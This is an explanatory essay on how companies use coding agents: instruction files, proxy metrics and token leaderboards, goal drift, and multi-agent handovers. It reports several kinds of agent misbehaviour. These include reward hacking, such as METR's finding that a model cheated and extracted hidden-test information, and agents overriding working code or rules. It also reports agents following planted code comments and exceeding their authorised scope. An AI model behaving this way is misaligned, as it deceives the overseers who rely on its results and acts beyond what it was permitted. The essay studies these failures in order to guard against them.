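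Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a similar result for success rates in 288 runs. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With only 17 tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point difference almost half the time, by Khatri's calculation. In the near misses, the agents mostly failed because they made programming errors or chose a poor design, which no fact about the repository would have prevented. A file could still prevent waste, as in one project where a warning that the full tests took over 20 minutes led Claude Code to run them less often.

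Both experiments counted a task as solved if the code passed the tests, so they would miss much of what a company wants from its instructions. If the shop's file tells agents to use its standard buttons, an agent can ignore this and still pass. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally do follow such rules. In their study, agents used one tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Voria and colleagues checked 6,541 agent-written commits in 268 repositories and found that agents followed instructions more often than not, but followed some consistently and others practically never. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will obey a new rule because it obeyed the last one, and should enforce important rules with automatic checks where it can.

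Following an instruction file can also cause trouble when the file is out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the instructions contradicted the existing code. Claude Code's choices matched the code only 7.5% of the time, and Codex's 0.8%. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to fit the old instructions, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Adding one sentence brought 91.4% of the two agents' choices into line with the code, and both agents reported the conflicts they found.

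That sentence helps when the code is right and the file is out of date, but a change of strategy can make both wrong. If the shop decides next year to advertise how easy it is to leave, its file may still include an instruction to show a discount first, and the existing page will still have seven screens. An agent that compares the two will find no conflict to report.

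## How a measured target comes to replace the goal

The online shop can reach its target of 10% fewer cancellations by making its cancellation page so tedious that customers give up. The number of cancellations is a proxy measure, a quantity that a company measures and rewards in place of the goal. Companies need proxies because goals like "be a shop that businesses are glad to buy from" are hard to measure. But once people's pay or standing depends on a proxy, they have a reason to improve the number in ways that don't advance the goal.

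### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

Steven Kerr described this problem in his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) sums up his argument as "you get what you pay for" and gives some later examples. Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits from repairs customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Heinz gave division managers bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year, so the managers shifted the timing of shipments to make earnings grow steadily, at some cost to the company.

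The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy, also in 1975. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Goodhart's law as people now usually state it, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording is a little too strong, because some measures remain useful as targets. Whether a measure does depends on how easily people can raise it without advancing the goal.

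In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who has several tasks and limited attention. A reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose an engineer at the online shop is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides her time. The shop asks her to spend 20 hours on new features and 20 on reliability. If it adds a bonus for each feature, the engineer in the model spends all her time on features, and perhaps works 45 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best bonus for the measured one is zero. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward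 finishing on time, while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so the builder can't easily save time by doing it badly.

Real engineers also care about their reputations and take pride in their work, so a small bonus is unlikely to make them abandon reliability altogether. The model still explains why a company can get worse results after it starts rewarding good work.

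### What happens when padding becomes cheap

The economist George Baker developed a related model of how much a company loses by rewarding a distorted measure. The version below uses Gibbons's simple form and invented numbers.

An engineer puts effort a₁ into features, worth 3 per unit to the company, and a₂ into reliability, worth 4 per unit. Each effort costs her a²/2, so every extra unit is harder than the last. The company can measure only features and pays her b for each unit. She does more until the next unit would cost her as much as it earns, so a₁ = b and a₂ = 0. The surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is

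3b − b²/2

The surplus is highest, at 4.5, when b is 3. If the company could also reward reliability, at a rate of 4, the surplus would be 12.5.

Now suppose the company counts pull requests, and the engineer can also open needless ones that count as much as real features. If opening a of them also takes a²/2 of effort, she produces b units of each. The surplus becomes 3b − b², so the best rate falls to 1.5 and the maximum surplus to 2.25. If coding agents then reduce the effort for needless pull requests tenfold, to a²/20, she produces 10b of them. The surplus becomes 3b − 5.5b², which is highest at a rate of about 0.27.

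| Situation | Reward rate | Measured output | Real features | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only features count | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Needless pull requests also count | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Agents make the needless ones ten times cheaper | 0.27 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| The same, but the company keeps the old rate | 1.5 | 16.5 | 1.5 | −7.9 |
| Agents make real features ten times cheaper too | 1.5 | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |

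In the first three rows, the company chooses the best possible rate, and measured output is always 3. A manager who looks only at the count would notice no difference, even though the number of real features falls by more than 90%. In the fourth row, the company goes from a surplus to a loss, but the manager would probably report a great success because measured output rises to 5.5 times its previous level.

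Making output easier to produce can therefore make an output measure less useful, but the last row shows that it doesn't have to. If agents reduce the effort of real work by the same factor as the effort of padding, the measure is as good as it was before they arrived, and the company gains a lot. In software, the effort of padding has probably fallen faster. A needless change doesn't have to solve anyone's problem, and agents have raised the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases.

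Gibbons also concludes from Baker's work that a measure can be closely correlated with value and still be a bad target. Before the shop introduces a bonus, the engineers who finish the most features may also open the most pull requests. But the shop can't infer from this what they will do once it pays them for pull requests. The measure is a good target only if the actions that raise it are valuable.

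### Four measures that companies use

Companies that use coding agents often report or reward the measures in this table. All of them are easy to collect, and agents have made them all easier to inflate.

| Measure | What managers hope it reflects | An easy way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | The amount of working software | Accept wordy code from an agent |
| Pull requests | Finished changes | Split one change into five |
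| Share of code written by AI | How much work agents have taken over | Have agents add code that nobody needs |
| Tokens consumed | How far employees have adopted AI | Leave agents running overnight |

The share of AI-written code can rise even if agents take over no additional useful work. Suppose agents write 80 of every 100 lines that a team merges. If the agents add another 100 lines that nobody needs, their share rises to 90%, although people still write the same 20 lines.

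A target doesn't always lead to this kind of behaviour. At the company with the doubling target, the typical pull request got larger.

Tokens are the small pieces of text, each roughly a fragment of a word, that AI models read and write. They are the strangest of the four because companies often pay for AI by the token, so rewarding employees for using tokens rewards them for spending the company's money.

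### Employees who compete to use tokens

By spring 2026, managers at Meta and Shopify had started to consider AI use in performance reviews, and employees at Meta and OpenAI were competing on internal leaderboards, according to Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing*. One OpenAI engineer used 210 billion tokens in a week. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, estimates in the same article that one agent running full time uses about 700 million tokens a week, so the engineer would have needed about 300 agents.

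Meta's token-use leaderboard was one employee's own idea, as Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. It covered more than 85,000 employees, who used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees left agents running for hours to increase their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. BetaKit's *Are you tokenmaxxing?* (2026) estimates that 60 trillion tokens could cost $180 million on one of Anthropic's mid-priced models, or about $2,100 per employee, though Meta's actual bill may have been quite different.

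Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use on leaderboards. Some employees had agents do unnecessary tasks to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which relies on Financial Times reporting. Amazon told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews. Several suspected that managers looked at the counts anyway, so the count worked as a target even without an official reward.

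The leaderboard probably caused more waste than the weekly target did. A developer who doesn't want to use AI can meet a weekly target by asking one trivial question, which costs almost nothing. A leaderboard always gives developers a reason to use more tokens, because a colleague may be about to overtake them.

Gergely describes similar behaviour at Microsoft and Salesforce in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Most of these accounts come from employees who spoke to journalists, and no company has published the share of its tokens that went to useless tasks. The accounts show that some people inflated their numbers, but not how many did.

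Companies changed course within months. Meta's leaderboard disappeared after the press reported on it, and Amazon scrapped its own. Fortune (2026) reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, told employees, "Please don’t use AI just for the sake of using AI". Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped employees' spending. By mid-June, Meta and AT&T were also capping employees' use of AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing*.

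A cap limits the waste, but it also restricts people who use tokens well. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became five to ten times more productive. If this is accurate, halving that engineer's budget would save half a salary and might lose the work of several people. But this is one exceptional engineer, and a colleague who used as many tokens might not become as productive. Neha Khera, an investor quoted by BetaKit, points out that higher spending may just mean that the employee's first prompt was poor and they had to keep trying.

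A better argument for rewarding AI use, at least for a while, is that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, made this point to Roytburg, though he also said that Amazon's contest didn't sound healthy. According to The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, Sonya Huang, a partner at Sequoia, goes further and says that everyone should be "tokenmaxxing", because whether employees have become enthusiastic about AI matters most. A simple target for weekly use might be enough to get people to try the tools, but after that a company learns little from token counts about whether the tools help. In July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reported that companies' AI costs were rising without a similar rise in productivity.

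### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

Coding agents can also reach a target while missing the goal, even though nobody pays them a bonus. Developers train them partly by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, automated tests check the result, and if the tests pass, training makes the agent's behaviour more likely in future. If the agent passed by taking a shortcut, training reinforces the shortcut. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking.

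*The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that tests can confirm that code passes them, but not that the agent did the work properly. An agent might find somebody else's solution, change the tests, or write code that works only for the cases it can see. Developers can prevent some of these shortcuts by preparing the environment carefully before the task starts, but others depend on where the agent looks for information while it works.

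Shortcuts of this kind can also make it hard to measure how capable an agent is. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow.

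When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no results. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, and the highest includes credit for work the model didn't do.

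OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far more capable than the best competing models. A company that counts the tickets its agents close has the same difficulty as METR, and often nobody there is checking for cheating.

Telling agents to use valid methods only slightly reduces how often they exploit shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and 57.1% of the judges' verdicts found that the final solution exploited one. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. The rate is high partly because the researchers planted the shortcuts, so it doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. It also depends on what counts as reward hacking. In one type of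 task, agents often looked at the correct answers in the test data, but the judges counted this only if the final solution used them.

An agent that has found a shortcut may keep using it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games and could remember the earlier ones. Three of the five models used a loophole, usually after several games, and then almost always used it again. The other two never used it in this part of the experiment. These were games, and each of the three models had only 20 runs, but if coding agents behave the same way, one successful shortcut could affect the rest of a long session.

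Some shortcuts look like real work. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairs, counts it as an exploit if an agent deliberately makes a temporary recovery instead of a lasting fix. At the online shop, an agent might respond to a nightly crash by restarting the system. A check five minutes later would show everything working, but the system would crash again the next night. An overworked engineer might do the same, but she would probably know the problem was still there and might tell somebody.

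Training agents until nobody detects any cheating may not solve the problem either, because detected cheating is itself a proxy. A model can reduce it by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour. It also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

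### Choosing better measures

Companies still have to measure something, because a chief executive with 500 engineers can't judge their work by talking to each of them. A poor measure can be better than none. In the worked example, rewarding only features brings in 4.5, while offering no reward brings in zero, because the engineer in that model does no unpaid work.

Some jobs are easy to measure well. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a company that installs car windscreens. When the company switched from salaries to payment per windscreen, output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new pay suited productive workers. Gibbons treats this as an exception, since few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor.

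Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often need to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward that seems to ignore one of them can be sensible. The online shop could reward one team for new features and another for keeping the site stable. Each reward would look foolish on its own, but the teams might argue their way to a reasonable compromise.

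Several measures can cover more of the goal than one, and they don't have to be very exact. Suppose the company in the worked example can measure reliability and pays the same rate for it as for features, even though reliability is worth more. The best rate is then 3.5 and the surplus is 12.25, almost as much as the 12.5 it would get with perfect rates. But if needless pull requests that take little effort also count, the surplus is only about 2. The company should therefore try to exclude these pull requests from the count as well as add the parts of the goal it left out.

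An agent can't write code to suit a **hidden test**, because it can't see or change the test. The shop could hold back a test that checks whether a customer can cancel in three clicks, and run it only when the page is finished. However, GPT-5.6 Sol used some of its intermediate submissions to METR's tasks to reveal information about the hidden tests. A company therefore has to keep such tests properly separate from the agents and limit what agents learn from each attempt.

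**Customer outcomes** are closer to the goal than any count of code, which is why Block wants customers' payments to guide what it builds. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes two weaknesses a measure can have. It can reward the wrong actions, or it can vary for reasons outside the worker's control. Customer outcomes often have the second weakness, because many things besides one engineer's work affect them. If 1,000 of the shop's subscribers normally cancel in 90 days, chance alone would usually produce anything from about 940 to 1,060 cancellations, so nobody could tell from that number whether a new feature had persuaded ten people to stay. Customer outcomes can also reward the wrong actions, as with the tedious cancellation page.

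People can judge things that nobody has found a way to measure. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer well known for paying workers by the piece, based about half of their pay on supervisors' opinions of their cooperation, dependability and innovation, according to Gibbons. But judging takes time, and supervisors can have favourites or be impressed by the large numbers on a dashboard. It is also harder to rely on judgement in a company that has removed managers.

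A company can combine these methods according to the task. For a payment system, where faults are costly and the correct result is clear, the shop should rely heavily on hidden tests. For the cancellation page, it would learn more by watching a few customers use the page and checking three months later whether those who stayed are still satisfied. Neither method measures how good an individual engineer is, and it may be better not to use them for that.

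Companies can also redesign jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and using strong incentives only in the first. Coding agents are already creating this division by leaving people the work that is hardest to measure, so companies should tie people's pay less closely to counts of output than they did before agents. GitLab's planned bonuses, which managers will decide individually, could fit this advice if managers have enough time to look at the work.

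## How agents depart from the goal during the work

Researchers use the term goal drift for an agent's gradual departure, during a task, from the objective or constraint that people gave it. Drift can happen even when the instruction states clearly what the company wants, so it differs from the problem of an incomplete ticket. It also differs from exploiting a test, because it can happen when there is no score to maximise.

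### Four causes of the same fault

Suppose the online shop wants to phone customers who cancel. Its instruction file tells agents to save each customer's reason for leaving together with the account number. An agent builds the page, but the reasons arrive without account numbers. This could have happened in several ways:

- The agent misread the rule, or lost track of it after hours of work on the layout.
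- It found an old comment in the code that warned against storing account numbers, and followed the comment.
- Its training had made it careful with personal data, and it put privacy above the shop's rule.
- It passed part of the job to another agent with the words "save the reason for leaving", and the rest of the rule got lost.

An automatic check for missing account numbers would catch the fault in every case, but it wouldn't show the shop what to change. A shorter instruction file may help an agent that loses track, but it wouldn't fix the old comment. The causes can also combine, since an agent that already tends to favour privacy will probably give more weight to a comment that supports doing so.

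### How researchers first measured drift

The measure behind the recent experiments comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. In their simulation, an agent manages an investment fund and has one goal, such as keeping the emissions of the companies it invests in as low as possible. News stories and emails from investors then push it towards a different goal, such as profit, but never order it to change. The researchers calculate the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal:

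drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If the agent puts 80% into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

The four models tested, all from 2024, each drifted to some degree. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated drift under this kind of pressure.

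Agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profit for a while and then return to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks even after 64. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Similarly, if the shop told a coding agent to stop using an old payment library, the agent might follow the rule in new code but leave the old calls in place.

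Arike and colleagues also tested whether agents drift because the instruction is far back in the conversation. They replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that an agent drifts mainly by imitating its earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

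### Rules that conflict with an agent's training

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, moved the test from stock trading to software. They put a rule in an AGENTS.md file and gave an agent 12 programming tasks in random order, each of which required it to keep or break the rule. They used three pairs of opposite rules:

| Rule that favours usefulness, convenience or speed | Opposite rule |
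|---|---|
| Send raw customer records to the analytics system | Anonymise all records first |
| Write the test accounts' passwords into the code | Keep these passwords out of the code |
| Rely on an earlier login check | Check the login again before each sensitive operation |

In half of the experiments, the code comments included arguments against the rule. Some were friendly tips from a colleague, and others were notices about auditors and fines. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with each of three models, GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

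GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to send raw records when there were no comments, but broke it almost every time when the comments contained arguments for privacy. When the comments contained arguments against relying on the earlier login check, it followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy, and both models increasingly left out the passwords that the rule required them to include. But when the rule itself required privacy or security, these two models hardly ever broke it, regardless of the comments.

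Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted most clearly away from privacy, and told the user that it was exporting full records "without anonymization". The direction of drift therefore depends on how a developer has trained its model, so when a company switches models, its agents may start to break a different rule.

The researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether the agent had clearly broken the rule on purpose. Without any comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also left out the required passwords more often as the tasks went on, but Gemini didn't classify these omissions as deliberate. The agents had probably failed to follow a detailed instruction. Gemini's judgments weren't fully consistent, so the split between deliberate violations and mistakes is less certain than the count of violations.

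Each experiment had only ten runs, so even an agent that broke a rule in all ten could have a true violation rate as low as about 70%. Some violations also may not have been failures. If a good engineer were told to put passwords in the code and then found a security reviewer's note forbidding it, she would stop and ask which instruction was current. Agents got no credit for doing this, because the experiment left refusals out of the count.

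The result is still a problem for companies, because an agent that trusts comments will also trust false ones. Saebo and colleagues note that anyone who can edit the code could invent a security concern to stop agents from following a legitimate rule. At the shop, a contractor could do this with two lines of comments, which don't affect the running program and which a hurried reviewer would probably skip.

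### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Agents often continue work that another agent started. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the earlier agent has already drifted. They used the simulated fund again, this time with profit as the goal, and tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their drift score runs from 0 to 1. If the agent has invested all its money, the score is the share of that money in the wrong stocks.

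The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let the newer model continue the run for ten more steps. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-235B continued to drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

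In a harder version, the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and failed to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all the drift within ten steps. The others typically invested new money correctly but didn't sell what GPT-4o mini had bought, the same weakness that Arike and colleagues had found. A model that passes a test of its own drift can therefore still continue another model's drift.

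In another test, which resembles a change of strategy, the researchers rewrote the goal in the agent's instructions halfway through a run and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A company that edits an instruction file while agents are working should therefore start new sessions, since a model may be influenced more by its own past actions than by the new text.

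Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choices there may have helped. The agents' goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but they were under pressure to treat the sickest first. A low drift score in this test means the agent kept following an instruction that most nurses would refuse, so less drift isn't always better.

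Menon and colleagues recommend watching what agents read when several of them work on a long task. A company can also withhold the earlier conversation from a new agent, as some do with reviewing agents, but the new agent may still copy patterns from the code.

### How far planted pressure resembles ordinary work

These experiments show that agents can drift, but not how often they do so in a company. A rough estimate needs three numbers:

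rules broken per day = changes per day × share that meet conflicting material × share of those in which the agent breaks the rule

Suppose agents produce 90 changes a day, 2% of the changes involve a comment that contradicts a rule, and the agent follows the comment half the time. Agents would then break a rule about once a day. Saebo and colleagues' experiment helps to estimate how often an agent follows such a comment. The 2% is invented, and none of these experiments measured it.

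The real share may well be low. Arike and colleagues concede that real agents are unlikely to face such stark choices or such explicit and persistent pressure. In most repositories, the people who write the comments also write the rules, so the two usually agree. But old repositories contain warnings that everyone has forgotten, and agents sometimes follow outdated instruction files even when the code contradicts them. Laboratory results could also make agents look more obedient than they are, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Menon and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their transcripts.

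Real sessions provide some evidence of drift, though in tone rather than goals. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, most of them software work, from 29 people. They copied each session at several points and asked the copies unrelated questions. A model that normally says it has no favourite programming language might answer "Python" after a long session. This shift was present at the first measurement and did not grow afterwards. It persisted after compaction, in which the agent's software replaces a long history with a summary. The size of the shift is very uncertain, because five AI judges disagreed even on its direction. But if goals drift as tone does, a company can't rely on short sessions or summaries to prevent it.

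Agents also exceeded their authorised scope outside such experiments in 2026, and OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't reliably stay within its scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These cases don't show which of the four causes was responsible.

### What gets lost between agents

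*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that occur when several agents share a job and each has information the others lack. In "scope distortion", the task changes as one agent passes it to another. In "delegation without integration", an agent hands out work but doesn't make proper use of the results.

Later agents may also trust earlier ones too much. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating the probability of an event. The later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's views until the one that was right gave in.

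The best-known figures on such failures come from a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who sorted the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in that study, about 42% of failures came from the specification, 37% from misalignment between agents and 21% from poor checking of the result. These percentages are shares of all failures, so they don't show how often agents fail. If a team of agents fails at 10% of its tasks, a share of 42% means that specification problems spoil about 4% of tasks. A team that fails at only 2% of its tasks could have the same shares.

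According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone wouldn't solve these problems, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with single agents, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave teams and single agents similar computing budgets. The table shows the average success rates of the worst and best team structures as percentage changes relative to a single agent's. For example, −10% means a fall from 50% to 45%.

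| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a game | −70% | −39% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could examine different sources at the same time. In the planning game, each step depends on the one before. One agent looked up a recipe, another checked the available materials and a third made the object, although a single agent could do all of this in three steps. Repairing one fault in a program is probably more like the game than financial analysis is. The software result is less certain than the others because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

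Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because if a single agent failed at 6% of tasks, a team of independent agents would then fail at more than 100%. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so if a single agent fails at 40% of tasks, a team would fail at 44% to 52%.

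The absolute success rates in both studies are out of date. The strongest models Kim and colleagues tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models are much more capable. The port of Bun shows that a team can now complete a very large job if a person corrects the process.

Better models may weaken the case for using teams of agents on smaller jobs. In Kim and colleagues' data, extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, and today's agents pass that level on many more tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* still reported new cases of poor communication between agents in October 2026, but it examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether such failures have become rarer.

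### A manager agent and its worker

Companies may still want a team if it costs less than a single strong agent. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) had an expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, manage a cheap one, GPT-5 mini, on 200 software repair tasks. The manager couldn't open the code. It read the problem, told the GPT-5 mini workers what to investigate, wrote a plan based on their reports and reviewed the result. Liu compared this setup with each model working alone, and with a simpler setup in which the expensive model only reviewed the cheap model's work. Token counts are Liu's estimates per task.

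| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Expensive tokens | Cheap tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive manager, cheap worker | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Expensive agent alone | 60% | 30,000 | 0 |
| Expensive reviewer, cheap worker | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Cheap agent alone | 51% | 0 | 15,000 |

The manager and worker did about as well as the expensive agent alone, and the two-point gap could easily be chance. Together they used more than twice as many tokens, so the arrangement saves money only if a cheap token costs less than about 39% as much as an expensive one.

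Reviewing alone added only two points to the cheap agent's result, while planning and reviewing together added 11. A company that uses its best model or engineer only at the end of the process may therefore be using them at the wrong stage. The comparison is imperfect because Liu improved the review-only version during the test.

Adding a manager didn't help when it ran on a cheap model. With GPT-5 mini as both manager and worker, the pair solved 21 of 50 tasks, compared with 22 for GPT-5 mini alone, and used about five times as many tokens. A difference of one task is too small to support Liu's conclusion that such a structure does harm. The manager wrote plausible plans that were wrong, and the worker carried them out.

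When Liu let workers use their own judgement in every round, they sometimes "improved" code that wasn't part of the task or abandoned the plan. When they had to follow the plan exactly, they couldn't adapt to mistakes in it, and in 8 of 50 tasks they produced no change at all. Workers solved the most tasks, 32 of the 50, when they had freedom in the first round and strict corrections afterwards. They solved 27 with freedom in every round and 26 when they had to follow the plan throughout.

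An agent may even need to depart from the plan to achieve the goal. In one of Liu's earlier tests, the worker fixed a fault only because it added a setting that the manager had left out. A company should therefore limit what an agent may change more strictly than how it does the work. For example, the agent that builds the shop's cancellation page might choose how to save the reasons for leaving, but have no permission to change the payment system.

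### Ten handovers in a row

Even reliable handovers can lose the goal if there are enough of them. Suppose each handover preserves the intent with probability 0.95. The probability that all ten do so is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

About four jobs in ten would therefore reach the last agent with something missing. The 0.95 is only an illustration, and in practice intent can be partly lost.

The calculation assumes that every handover is equally likely to succeed, whatever the task and whatever happened before. In practice, losses probably cluster in vague tasks. If half of all tasks are clear and their handovers succeed 99% of the time, while the other half are vague and theirs succeed 91% of the time, the average is still 95%. But 90% of the clear tasks and 39% of the vague ones arrive intact, or 65% overall. The company would gain most by clarifying the vague tickets.

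An early mistake can also cause later ones. This doesn't change the 60%, because a job with one loss has already failed, but it makes the result worse and harder to repair. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors that spread between agents like an infection. Suppose six agents all read each other's messages. In each round, an agent with an error has a 10% chance of passing it to each of the other five and a 30% chance of dropping it. At first, the number of agents with the error grows by about 5 × 10% − 30% = 20% per round.

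Checks can improve the odds considerably. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes a coordinator that detects each error with a fixed probability d. If it also repairs every error it detects, and wrongly rejects a share f of sound handovers in a way that spoils them, each handover succeeds with probability

0.95 × (1 − f) + 0.05 × d

| Check at each handover | All ten preserve the intent |
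|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Repairs half of the losses, spoils nothing | 78% |
| Repairs 80% of the losses, spoils nothing | 90% |
| Repairs half of the losses, spoils 3% of sound handovers | 58% |

A check that spoils only 3% of sound handovers can therefore do more harm than good, because there are 19 sound handovers for every faulty one. Checking only the final result avoids this repeated damage, but the company then discovers errors late and may have to redo all ten steps. The final checker also needs the original goal, because comparing the result with the last agent's instructions would miss everything lost before that agent received them.

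### What supervision during a task achieves

A supervisor can also step in during the work, before a small departure does much damage. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares this with planning beforehand and checking afterwards. A small model supervised other small models that searched for answers to factual questions. Without supervision, a single agent and a team of five both scored between 42 and 43 out of 100. The table shows how many points each kind of supervision added, before and after the researchers trained the supervisor for the job.

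| Supervision | Untrained supervisor | Trained supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, plan beforehand | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| One agent, check afterwards | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| One agent, step in during the work | +1.8 | +6.7 |
| Team, step in at about a quarter of turns | −1.0 | +3.9 |
| Team, step in at every handover | −7.1 | +5.3 |

Supervision during the work helped the single agent most, though the supervisor stepped in only about once per task. An untrained supervisor that stepped in at every handover lowered the team's score and raised its average number of turns from 9 to 24. Training the supervisor reversed the effect. More supervision is therefore useful only if the supervisor can tell when something has gone wrong, as in the handover calculation.

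These were small models and search tasks, and "drift" mostly meant wasting time on a topic the agent had already covered. The supervisor also learned from questions with known answers. A company could train a supervisor the same way on software tasks with reliable tests, but it has no known answers for whether a cancellation page is fair.

People can supervise agents too, but an engineer who approves every step soon becomes the bottleneck. Automatic permissions can stop an agent and call her only when it is about to do something hard to undo or change files outside its task. But if a supervisor has read only the ticket for the cancellation page, she will steer an agent that strays from its task back to the seven screens.

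## Who answers for what agents produce

Some faulty work will reach customers however well a company supervises its agents, and somebody has to answer for it. Before agents, this was often the engineer who wrote the change or the colleague who approved it. Answering for a change involves several responsibilities, and when agents write the code, the same one or two people no longer hold them all.

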